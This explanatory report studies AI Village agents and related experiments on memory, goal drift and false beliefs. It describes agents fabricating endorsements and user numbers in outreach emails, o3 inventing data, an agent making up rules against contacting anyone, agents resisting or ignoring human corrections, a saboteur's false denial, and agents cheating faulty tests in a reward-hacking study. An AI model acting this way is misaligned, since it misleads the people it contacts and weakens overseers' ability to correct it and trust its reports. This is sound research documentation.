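Building storage was the agents' work that day, despite the summary's complaint that they spent enormous numbers of actions on it instead of using it for work. The complaint applies better to a day in February 2026 described in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, when more than a dozen agents expanded a log of the Village's history from 276 events to 487. This took up most of the day for most of the Village. The day before, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written 28 essays, including one on how groups of agents forget things.

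Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found that the agents rarely returned to such records. They wrote guides for newcomers but did not show them to new agents. They also recorded lessons, then later rediscovered the same lessons. Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to document events and conversations, but the AI Village team found that many of the memories in it were distorted or missing.

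### Drift from assigned goals

Some agents strayed from their goals despite a reminder in every prompt, and o3 was the best-known example. In August 2025, the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 spent the whole time scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. A model wrote that summary without seeing inside the agents' computer sessions, so "the whole time" may be an exaggeration. But in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky writes that o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for neglecting their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks.

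The notes may have contributed, since an agent that records a half-finished spreadsheet at each consolidation will find an unfinished task in its next session. However, o3 and GPT-5 kept separate notes and both came from OpenAI, which suggests that some of the tendency came from training. GPT agents strayed together again in January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader and all of them left to set up a team to run the election's infrastructure.

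Direct instructions from people did not always help. In September 2025, according to the timeline, the agents abandoned a debating tournament to catalogue supposed software bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to focus on the debates. They later found they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

The Global Data Mosaic is an example of drift without an assigned goal. During a few free days in August 2025, the organisers encouraged the agents to think of uses for a tool that let them ask people to do things in the physical world. Claude Opus 4 suggested a work of art large enough to see from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt, and the other agents began adding to it. Kozobarich recounts that five minutes later the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and activities in 24 time zones.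 o3 drew a flowchart for handling the data.

Each addition made sense given the previous ones, since a hunt needs locations, the locations need records, and the records need to be stored somewhere. No agent asked whether anyone would take part. The project then stalled for two days because the agents could not share a working link to its online form. It resumed when a human found the right address.

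Other agents stopped too early. During a series of short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised several times that it would now make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. The organisers eventually added an automatic message that prods idle agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resumed work only after repeated prods. In February 2026, another agent noted that for the second session in a row it had set out to look for gaps in the Village's projects but stopped after collecting preliminary data.

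Kozobarich argues that agents both do too much and stop too soon because open-ended goals give them no clear sign that they have finished. An agent playing Pokémon can count badges, and one running a shop can check its bank balance. An agent asked to reduce poverty has to invent its own measure of success, and the easiest things to count are pages written or checks completed.

An agent can also drift from its goal as rules accumulate in its notes. In summer 2026, the organisers' prompt gave Luna, one of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the goal of contacting other AI agents. The AI Village team found Luna's notes full of rules it had made for itself against messaging or bothering anyone, which went further than the organisers' own restrictions on contacting people.

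### Two fundraisers, a year apart

In April 2025, the organisers asked the first four agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. For the Village's first anniversary, they set nearly the same goal for newer models, with a similar number of running hours.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charities | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
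| Public access to the group chat | Yes | No |
| Contacting strangers | Allowed | Banned, later possible with approval |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |

The first campaign, a fundraiser, lasted more than 30 working sessions of about two hours each. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* gives most of the credit to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. It was the only one of the original four agents to stay throughout, as the organisers replaced the others with newer models. The agents spent so much time on documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. Visitors also distracted them with requests for a computer game, cat videos and maths lessons in Spanish, but Tekofsky later identified the human audience as the main source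 of donations.

In 2026, the agents produced far more, including a 29-page campaign site, two games, a quiz and a promotional video. But they had a much smaller human audience, and strict rules limited their efforts to reach people. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) reported during the campaign, in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, that Binksmith had forbidden unsolicited outreach to humans. In late 2025, the organisers had found that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to strangers, most of them containing false claims. Midway through the 2026 campaign, the organisers added a tool for requesting permission, but a fault lost all the requests made on its first day.

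The Village agents mostly promoted the fundraiser to other AI agents, who had no money to give. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village and kept doing so. On ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents, an Opus agent had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments Tekofsky counted.

The agents also worked hard to prove that the campaign was honest. They expected people to distrust a fundraiser run by AI, so they pointed donors to official links and public receipts under the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." The concern was reasonable, but Kozobarich found that they spent more effort on verification than on reaching potential donors. She acknowledges that the rules made outreach harder. The agents could always check their own claims without asking permission.

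The agents also had the wrong target for weeks. They believed the 2025 campaign had raised $232, a figure they had seen on a page belonging to Claude Sonnet. When their total reached $235, Gemini 3.1 Pro celebrated in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*. Binksmith corrected them on day 378 of the Village, in mid-April, and they raised their target immediately, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

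This mistake shows a limit of notes that belong to a single agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had led the first campaign, had left the Village in February. The agents leading the new campaign had joined later and had no notes of their own about the first. The right total was in the Village's public timeline, and they could have used the history search, but they already had a number and so had no reason to check.

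One human supporter, posting as Minuteandone, helped more from day to day than the organisers did. The supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could create a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, pointed out broken links and a misleading thank-you letter generator, and suggested making a game. The agents responded within minutes. The campaign ended with 17 donors.

The public had lost interest in AI fundraisers, and the agents had lost most of their contact with the public, so Tekofsky does not conclude that the newer models are worse at raising money. For the same reasons, the two totals are weak evidence about whether better notes or better models help with a long campaign. GPT-5.4 did drop the goal cleanly when the fundraiser was over. In the final days, it went through dozens of pages, changing "are raising money" to "raised money" and labelling the campaign as archived.

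### Failures that later models stopped showing

The organisers' review of 2025 reports clear progress within the year. o3 regularly abandoned goals and imagined that it had a phone or a budget, whereas GPT-5.2 had shown neither problem by the time of the review. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up, but Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks. Opus 4.5 worked at about twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while the older model completed eight of each.

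Progress in 2026 was less even. If all the GPT agents left the election in January, GPT-5.2 was among them, since it had joined by the end of 2025. GPT-5.4 didn't pause itself for no apparent reason, as GPT-4o had, or get stuck in loops like GPT-4.1, but it looked busy while repeatedly searching the Village's history for news. In August 2026, the AI Village team wrote that many agents had drifted from their goals over time and that some hardly responded to them. The team's main examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were both models from 2025.

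The emphasis on checking lasted longest. During the census in November 2026, GPT-5.4 spent weeks rereading the other agents' proposed changes, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*. The rereading was part of the assigned project, and it caught misquotations and characters that crashed the software. The profile of GPT-5.5 is more critical and describes that model's weakness as "treating rigor as the product".

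The organisers were also changing the harness. They lengthened the working day, closed the chat, added tools and rewrote prompts, and they ask researchers to read their log of these changes before drawing conclusions about the agents' behaviour over time. An agent that stays on its goal in 2026 may be running on a better model, but it also gets fewer unrelated requests from visitors, such as requests for cat videos.

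### One agent of each model

The Village has almost always run a single agent on each model, with a single set of notes. Tekofsky calls its events "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. If an agent expects every button to fail, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the cause may be the model or a run of bad luck that it recorded early and has reread ever since. To tell which, the organisers would need to run several copies of a model from blank notes, or give one agent's notes to another. They have the material for such tests, since the dataset contains about 165,000 saved notes and a retired agent can return with its notes intact.

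An agent's behaviour also depends on the other agents. In the original week of games, the agents announced in the chat which games they were winning, and others switched to those and scored better. When the organisers repeated the week without letting the agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found, and they were less successful. In a few other trials, a single agent was usually about as effective on a Village goal as the whole group.

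One model, Claude Opus 4.5, did have two agents. The organisers added the second, in a harness based on Claude Code, to find out whether their own harness was limiting the models. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. This suggests that the Village's rules for notes were not an unusual handicap for that model. It is also mild evidence that two copies of a model can have separate histories without one becoming much more capable than the other. But the organisers relied on impressions, and both agents worked in the same Village with the same companions. Binksmith compares only the agents' capability, so they could still have differed in what they remembered or which projects they kept returning to.

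## False claims in the AI Village's shared records

The agents in the AI Village keep separate notes but share a group chat and documents, so a false claim can spread from one agent to others. One agent states it in the chat, and others agree or begin to act on it. At their next consolidation, several of them write it in their notes, often without recording who said it first or whether anyone checked. In later sessions, each of these agents finds the claim in its own notes, and the others confirm it from theirs. The records look independent, but they all come from one message. Gemini's summaries about the Tea supported each other in much the same way, but they all belonged to a single agent.

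### The list of 93 contacts

In June 2025, while four agents were preparing the public reading of their story, o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Sonnet took o3's message as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. The empty export probably encouraged them, since it looked like the remains of lost data. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline entry written by Claude, says that o3 also reported checksums, codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that were not there. The agents kept looking even though people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list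 from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version also included three event venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets.

These replacements could have made the mistake harder to undo, because an agent in a later session would have found a real file with real addresses in it. The agents eventually accepted that the original had never existed. Tekofsky estimates that the mistake took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents worked two hours a day, so this was practically all their working time for four days.

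The agents also believed that their sign-up form had received responses and then lost them. Binksmith told them this was wrong, and that one of them had probably made it up before they all recorded it. Three days later, Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups.

The agents also lost some true information during the same weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated artwork for the event, never managed to share most of it, and forgot that it existed. AI Digest does not know why the group remembered a nonexistent list but forgot the artwork. One likely reason is that the agents discussed the list every day, so they all kept adding it to their notes, whereas only Gemini was working on the artwork.

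### A rejection that became an endorsement

In autumn 2025, the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website where people could check whether they qualified for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the charity rejected Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate replies.

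Sonnet 4.5 inferred from Heifer's polite refusal that somebody there must have read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, and called this "social proof". According to Kozobarich, the agents then recorded the supposed validation in their notes as something to mention in all future emails.

The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told one organisation that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, though o3 had run that test. In another email, it credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seemed the most truthful agent until then, added that Heifer saw potential in it for addiction recovery programmes. By the end of the campaign, the agents were claiming that Heifer used it to check the eligibility of more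 than 100 million people.

Opus 4.1 had correctly understood and recorded its own rejection, and had also recorded Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. The harness included both entries in every prompt, yet Opus 4.1 went on to write that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. It made this error because it failed to connect the two entries, not because the notes had lost the fact that contradicted the claim.

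Few outsiders read these claims. The agents had made up most of the email addresses, both in this campaign and in a later one promoting a puzzle game, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

### Lying and inheriting a falsehood

An agent lies when it asserts something it takes to be false, so an agent that repeats a false entry from its notes is not lying if it has no reason to doubt the entry. The most direct evidence of lying is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the team had not noticed a single case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then doing so. But the organisers' later review of 2025 covered 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one summary in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. For example, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they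 had never taken.

The true number is probably higher, because a summary can omit a remark from the full reasoning, and a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted. The count also covers only when an agent first makes up a claim. An agent that makes up a web address on Monday and records it may sincerely repeat it on Tuesday, and so may every agent that read the chat.

o3 seems to have done this often. When it could not find real data, it filled the gap with plausible placeholders. Starting from blank notes, it once got stuck opening a Twitter account and proposed an invented name and password. Tekofsky suspected that o3 later forgot such data was fake as it compressed its notes. The team compared it with the other models and concluded that this happened a lot with o3, but published no figures. After months of such claims, the organisers removed o3 from the Village.

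The Heifer emails are harder to classify. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. But Sonnet 4.5's original mistake does not fully explain the emails, because the agents also exaggerated when they promoted the puzzle game, and no colleague's false claim had prompted them to. Most of those emails were accurate at first and became inaccurate after five to ten messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and user numbers. In its reasoning, it described the numbers as a way to "demonstrate relevance" but did not write that they were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the same chat, sent seven truthful emails.

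This distinction affects how people can fix the problem. If an agent has inherited a false claim, correcting its notes and those of the other agents may be enough, but an agent that tends to embellish whenever it tries to persuade someone will soon add new false claims to the corrected notes.

### The saboteur's denial

In March 2026, the organisers had 12 agents build a computer game together under rules that rewarded deception. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!*, each agent rolled a virtual die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day. A saboteur had to slip references to eggs into the game and keep its role secret, while the others could vote to exclude a suspect until the next day. The organisers told each agent to write its role privately in its notes.

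Claude Sonnet 4.5 once mentioned in a routine progress update in the group chat that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 immediately pointed this out, and Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped chat log. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet replied, "Internal memory ≠ chat messages," and said the others were confusing its private notes with the public chat.

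The reply was false but plausible, because every agent had written its role in its notes that morning. Viewers can read those notes on the Village's website, but the rules barred agents from looking up each other's roles there, so Opus 4.5 had most likely learned of the roll from the chat. Although the log was accurate and still available, other agents began to doubt it, and some could not find the message. Opus 4.5, which had been right from the start, apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

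Sonnet may have been playing the game well, since saboteurs were supposed to hide their role. It may also have lost track of what it had posted. The rules required all agents to reveal their roles at the end of each day, which should have settled the matter. But Kozobarich does not report whether any agent recorded the doubts in its notes.

The agents also accepted evidence that did not exist. GPT-5 had been quiet on the first day because of technical problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that it was a saboteur. DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spacing in GPT-5's code and read the result as a hidden reference to eggs. The other agents voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which apologised. Tekofsky writes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that GPT-5 was never a saboteur. In both episodes, the agents could have checked the chat log or the code, but they gave more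 weight to another agent's confident interpretation. The game gave them reasons for suspicion that ordinary work would not, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

### When people correct the agents

According to Kozobarich, the agents usually accept corrections from people, as they did when Binksmith corrected their fundraising target. But they can resist when a correction contradicts something the whole group remembers. In one incident, they imagined that a document existed and spent a day searching for it. When people told them there was no such document, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. They pointed to their logs, which accurately recorded the search and their discussion of whether the document was real, but didn't prove that it existed.

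One of the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 later described the episode in a history of the Village as a formative moment in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that reads this learns a false fact and a precedent for overruling the organisers. The practical effect may be small, since the agents rarely return to their histories. Kozobarich does not date the incident, which resembles the search for the 93 contacts. If they are the same event, the history also has the ending backwards, because the agents eventually accepted that the contact list had never existed.

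The agents only had to replace one number with another to accept a new fundraising target. Accepting that the document had never existed meant concluding that a day of their own work was based on something made up, even though every entry about that work seemed to show that the document was real.

Agents can also acknowledge a correction without acting on it. During the sabotage game, a technical fault made the Opus 4.5 agent that runs on Claude Code look suspicious, and the other agents voted to exclude it. The next day, an organiser explained that the fault was real. The agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand. One of them later recorded, contrary to the organiser's explanation, that the excluded agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

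A person who corrects an agent usually sees only its reply, but whether the correction lasts depends on what the agent writes at its next consolidation and, in a group, on what all the others write too. To check, an overseer would need to read the notes afterwards. Even a correct entry may not be enough, since Opus 4.1 kept Heifer's rejection in its notes and still advertised Heifer's support.

Agents should not believe every human either. The Village agents had some reason to discount what strangers told them about the contact list, because visitors to the chat had trolled them in the first months. Evidence that an agent can check for itself is safer than an appeal to authority. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer offered such evidence, using time-stamped records to dispute the agents' story that someone had impersonated Opus 4.5.

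Claims about the present are easier to correct because an agent can test them. For almost a year, the agents were wrong about who was allowed to turn on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites. In February 2026 they found out that any of them could, according to AI Digest. They had no such test for a document they believed somebody had lost.

### Experiments on false group memories

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily a group can give an agent a false memory. Its subject is named after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. The researchers first had 13 models answer 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. Each model then read a discussion in which other agents, as instructed, argued for the same wrong answer. The researchers repeated the question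 either at once or, to imitate consolidation, in a new conversation where the model had only a short summary of what it had concluded from the discussion.

The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

| Model | Asked at once | Asked after consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
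| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 85% |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely once the discussion was no longer in its context. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of its false answers, and Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, gave even more. So consolidation can remove a falsehood or entrench it, depending on the model.

In another version, the agents played roles, such as an expert or a doubter who eventually gives in. This misled most models more at first, but the published results after consolidation are unreliable. GPT-5 reportedly changed fewer than 2% of its correct answers, while its overall error rate rose from 18% to 39%. These figures cannot both be true, because that rise would require far more correct answers to become wrong.

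The experiment shows that agreement among agents can override what a model already knows. It does not show how a Village agent would fare, because the questions were about general knowledge and a model could draw on its training to answer them. A model could not know from its training whether o3 had a mailing list. But Village agents can open a file or search a mailbox to check a claim, which the agents in the experiment could not do.

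Xu and colleagues also tried to train models to resist false consensus. When they trained Llama 3.1-8B only on examples of resisting the group, it began to reject good advice too, abandoning 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents supported them. Adding examples of accepting valid guidance cut this to about 1% and preserved most of the resistance. An agent trained only to trust its own memory could therefore be harder for humans to correct.

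*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to the Village. The researchers grouped five ordinary agents with one instructed to promote a false claim. Each agent had private notes, exchanged messages with others and could search a shared collection of web pages. An agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could then find. When tested alone, each of the ten models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds of interaction, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B.

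The researchers then repeated the test with two small models and silenced the promoter halfway through. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. The articles and the agents' notes were enough to sustain the belief, which suggests that claims made by an agent like o3 persist among the other agents after it is removed.

Corrections helped, but none eliminated the false beliefs. In one setting, 84% of the agents accepted the false claims when nobody intervened. Publishing articles that refuted the claims reduced this to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 28%. A general reminder to think independently, in place from the start, reduced it only to 80%. These results support Binksmith's decision to tell all the agents exactly which memory was wrong. But in the experiment an advocate kept promoting the false claims, whereas the Village's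 agents mostly passed on falsehoods without anyone instructing them to.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a way of working from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade them to write code specially to pass the tests. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. A cheating agent made that test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

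When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, where an automatic label showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Later corrections undid only part of the effect. When the record also included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

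The Heifer claim spread after Sonnet 4.5 described the tool as "validated", and that label may have influenced the other agents in a similar way. But Vaid studied agents that broke a rule they could read, while the Village's agents repeated claims that many of them apparently believed. Most of Vaid's experiments also used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Because the Village mixes models, some of its agents may resist a claim or a bad practice more than others.

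Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat. In the Village, where the harness regularly clears each agent's history, a bad habit might fade sooner than a false fact, which a single line in the notes can preserve.

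## Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that it was trapped and under attack

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the AI Village on 24 April 2025 and was still there in November 2026, so its history shows how long a false belief can last in one agent's notes. It often missed the buttons it was trying to click. In 2025 it concluded that its computer was broken and that it was trapped, and by 2026 it was writing that an intelligent enemy was attacking it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, published when the agent had run for more than 1,427 hours, attributes "unique mental health problems" to it. In this section, "belief" refers only to what Gemini wrote and did, because the record can't show anything more.

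### The shop competition

On 26 June 2025, the organisers told each agent to open its own merchandise store and try to make the most profit. According to AI Digest's timeline, Gemini had spent three of the free days before the contest debugging Firefox, and had accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support.

Gemini later wrote about the contest in AI Village's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the organisers added corrections. It described two weeks of system failures in which Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form, the "Publish" button did not respond, and a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue. It said it then lost access to its design files, terminal, browser and finally email. According to the organisers, Gemini caused most of these "bugs" itself by clicking in the wrong place or filling in the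 wrong field, then blamed the system. They confirmed one real fault, in the software that connected Gemini to its terminal.

On 9 July, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on the website Telegraph. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes Gemini's complaint of "a fundamentally broken environment". Gemini also wrote that it could not ask for help through normal channels, but it had already emailed the organisers' help desk and ignored the reply.

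The next day, two of the organisers, Zak and Larissa, intervened. Zak found that Gemini was misusing a tool that gives the coordinates of items on the screen, so it was clicking on the wrong things. They restarted its computer. At about this time, five days before the contest ended, Gemini put a Japanese bear T-shirt on sale and made four sales.

In its later account, Gemini reported Zak's finding and called the experience humbling, but it still presented the earlier failures as real. It also described a last-minute rush to list the shirt after "more bugs on other platforms", although it had finished with days to spare. It suggested giving its $22 profit to a project for making browsers more stable.

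### Corrections in 2025

Over the following months, Gemini gave its supposed bugs names such as "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". Kozobarich and Horwitz call Gemini the Village's self-appointed "Bug Czar" in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. It once led the other agents in a week of debugging that produced a list of 26 bugs. When the agents' goal was to write blogs, it titled two of its 17 posts "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

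The organisers tried to change this. In late September 2025, they had the agents spend a week giving each other what they called therapy for recurring problems. Tekofsky writes that the agents reminded each other to avoid loops and check where a bug came from. In December, Binksmith told them that most of their problems were user error. Gemini recorded this in its notes as "The Great Misinterpretation" and called the failures it had named "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

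Gemini's correction was thorough, but it did not last. In a chess tournament later that month, Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk. It was the last day, so the staff told it to do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused them of not taking the report seriously, withdrew, and began recording the other agents' difficulties as the tournament's historian. Kozobarich and Horwitz do not report whether the December entry was still in its notes. Even if it was, it may not have helped, because Gemini had rejected a list of old bugs in it but had not recorded what to do the next time a click failed.

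Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also convinced Claude agents that the environment was broken, and Kozobarich and Horwitz watched those agents stop attempting tasks as a result. At one point, the agents believed that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. Gemini could then read messages in the group chat that seemed to confirm its notes.

### From a broken computer to an enemy

By February 2026, Gemini was writing about "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers". On 25 May, while the other agents worked on the day's goal of improving their memory, it reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" and said it could make no progress. AI Digest thinks this was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. Gemini also wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which it claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", and built a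 simulation to let people experience the supposed attacks.

By June, Gemini 2.5 Pro was neglecting its assigned goals. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a model-written summary that quotes the chat, describes a week in which other agents played text adventure games. By then Gemini had been repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken" for weeks. It never officially played its game, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but recorded 58 attacks on its environment. It also tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish its manifesto there.

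Gemini kept working on a purpose that nobody had assigned. It returned to the adversary after the harness cleared its context, and it added new attacks to its record. The organisers' goal was in every prompt, but Gemini's own project influenced its actions more.

### How the belief could sustain itself

Tekofsky suggests that the notes helped to produce the belief during the shop competition. Gemini recorded repeated errors, which led it to expect that the next misclick would also be a system bug. Step by step, this would work as follows:

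1. Gemini clicks beside a button, and nothing happens.
2. It concludes that the button is broken.
3. At consolidation, it writes down the bug.
4. In the next session, it reads the entry as an established fact and expects more faults.
5. It misses another button, takes this as the fault it expected, and adds a new entry.

When Gemini later rewrites its notes, it can drop the details of what it clicked. Gemini also averages 176 computer actions per hour, according to AI Digest's November 2026 profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. If one in a hundred missed its target, Gemini would collect about 14 apparent faults in an eight-hour day. An occasional real fault, like the one in its terminal, would make the others more believable.

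Tekofsky's explanation does not cover why Gemini went from blaming bugs to blaming an enemy, but the growing list of faults may have contributed. Dozens of unrelated faults on one computer would be a strange coincidence, and a single adversary would explain them all.

Once Gemini had adopted this explanation, it could interpret success as further evidence. On 22 June, it searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", looking for a program to control its firewall, and got ordinary results. It wrote that the query had "successfully bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary must be filtering by keyword. When Gemini searched for the Tea in Pokémon, the game gave it little evidence against its belief, but here it received such evidence and counted it as support.

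### Nine minutes in June 2026

That same day, the organisers made helping Gemini the whole Village's goal. Tekofsky told the other agents that they could control Gemini's computer through their browsers if it asked them to. She also asked them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real", so they were not supposed to play along with its belief.

Gemini 2.5 Pro welcomed the other agents as allies against the blockade. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that it might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro started to take over 2.5 Pro's computer without asking, then decided to calm the situation first. When 2.5 Pro set out to dismantle its firewall, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried what AI Village calls "therapy speak", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 2.5 Pro bluntly that it was imagining the attacks. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead.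 Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were all talking at once and proposed waiting for an answer.

Gemini replied that it would prove its case with Firestarter, a long-abandoned firewall program. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to touch the firewall, and pointed out that Firestarter was the wrong tool. Gemini then decided that using Firestarter immediately would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

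The other agents recommended two harmless tests. One used `curl`, a command that fetches a web page. The other was a simulated software installation, which would show whether the computer could find everything it needed without changing anything. Both worked. Opus 4.6 also explained that the blocked connections Gemini had found were normal for a firewall. Gemini wrote that the tests had disproved its "network blockade hypothesis" and continued:

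- "I am formally retracting my 'hostile adversary' framework."

AI Village reports that the agents took nine minutes to persuade Gemini. AI Digest places the tests about an hour after Tekofsky's message and estimates that Gemini's whole change of course that day took three hours, so the nine minutes may cover only part of the process.

This correction probably worked better than the one in December largely because of the tests. In December, Binksmith had told Gemini that it was generally mistaken about its bugs. In June, Gemini was claiming specifically that something was blocking its network, which it could check itself with one command. A concrete question about money had similarly stopped the "Happy Hour" in Andon Labs' shop. However, Gemini also had the attention of the entire Village and a new goal that described it as struggling, and either may have helped.

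Gemini gave up the belief but continued the project it had inspired. With the others' help, it installed Hyphanet that afternoon, although several agents typing into the same terminal kept disrupting each other's commands. Gemini no longer believed it was being censored, but it still used the network to publish "A New Doctrine", an account of its retraction.

### What lasted and what did not improve

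By the end of the day, Gemini's notes contained the full correction, and it was still there a week later, after at least one setback. According to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), a frozen computer kept Gemini from acting for most of 24 June. A month earlier, Gemini had described a disk problem as an attack.

Gemini accepted the Village's goals again, but AI Village found that it was no better at achieving them. It still misclicked and had odd ideas about how to solve technical problems. It also went back to blaming bugs, though it no longer blamed an adversary. The correction changed what Gemini tried to do but could not make it better at locating a button. At most, a note could have reminded it to check where it had clicked before reporting a bug.

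Gemini's later work fits this explanation. In July, its goal became writing a web serial, which required little clicking. It pasted chapters into the chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 published them and corrected the continuity errors. The serial passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October, so Gemini could keep up a long project when another agent handled the tasks it was bad at.

AI Digest's profile, also written by a model, says the retraction "didn't hold for long". In most of the profile's later examples, though, Gemini blames its tools too quickly but doesn't claim an attack. Twice it misread a list and thought all its code repositories had vanished. It also reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then conceded that its test was flawed. It came closest to the old belief when it announced an "unauthorized" fake serial that turned out to be its own work. The opening of its November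 notes mentions no enemy, only a "critical GUI failure" (a failure of the screen interface) and its own "initial overconfidence".

### Was it the notes or the model?

Tekofsky also writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro "tends to catastrophize". If so, it might treat setbacks as disasters with or without notes. The best evidence for this comes from short conversations in which the models had no notes. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

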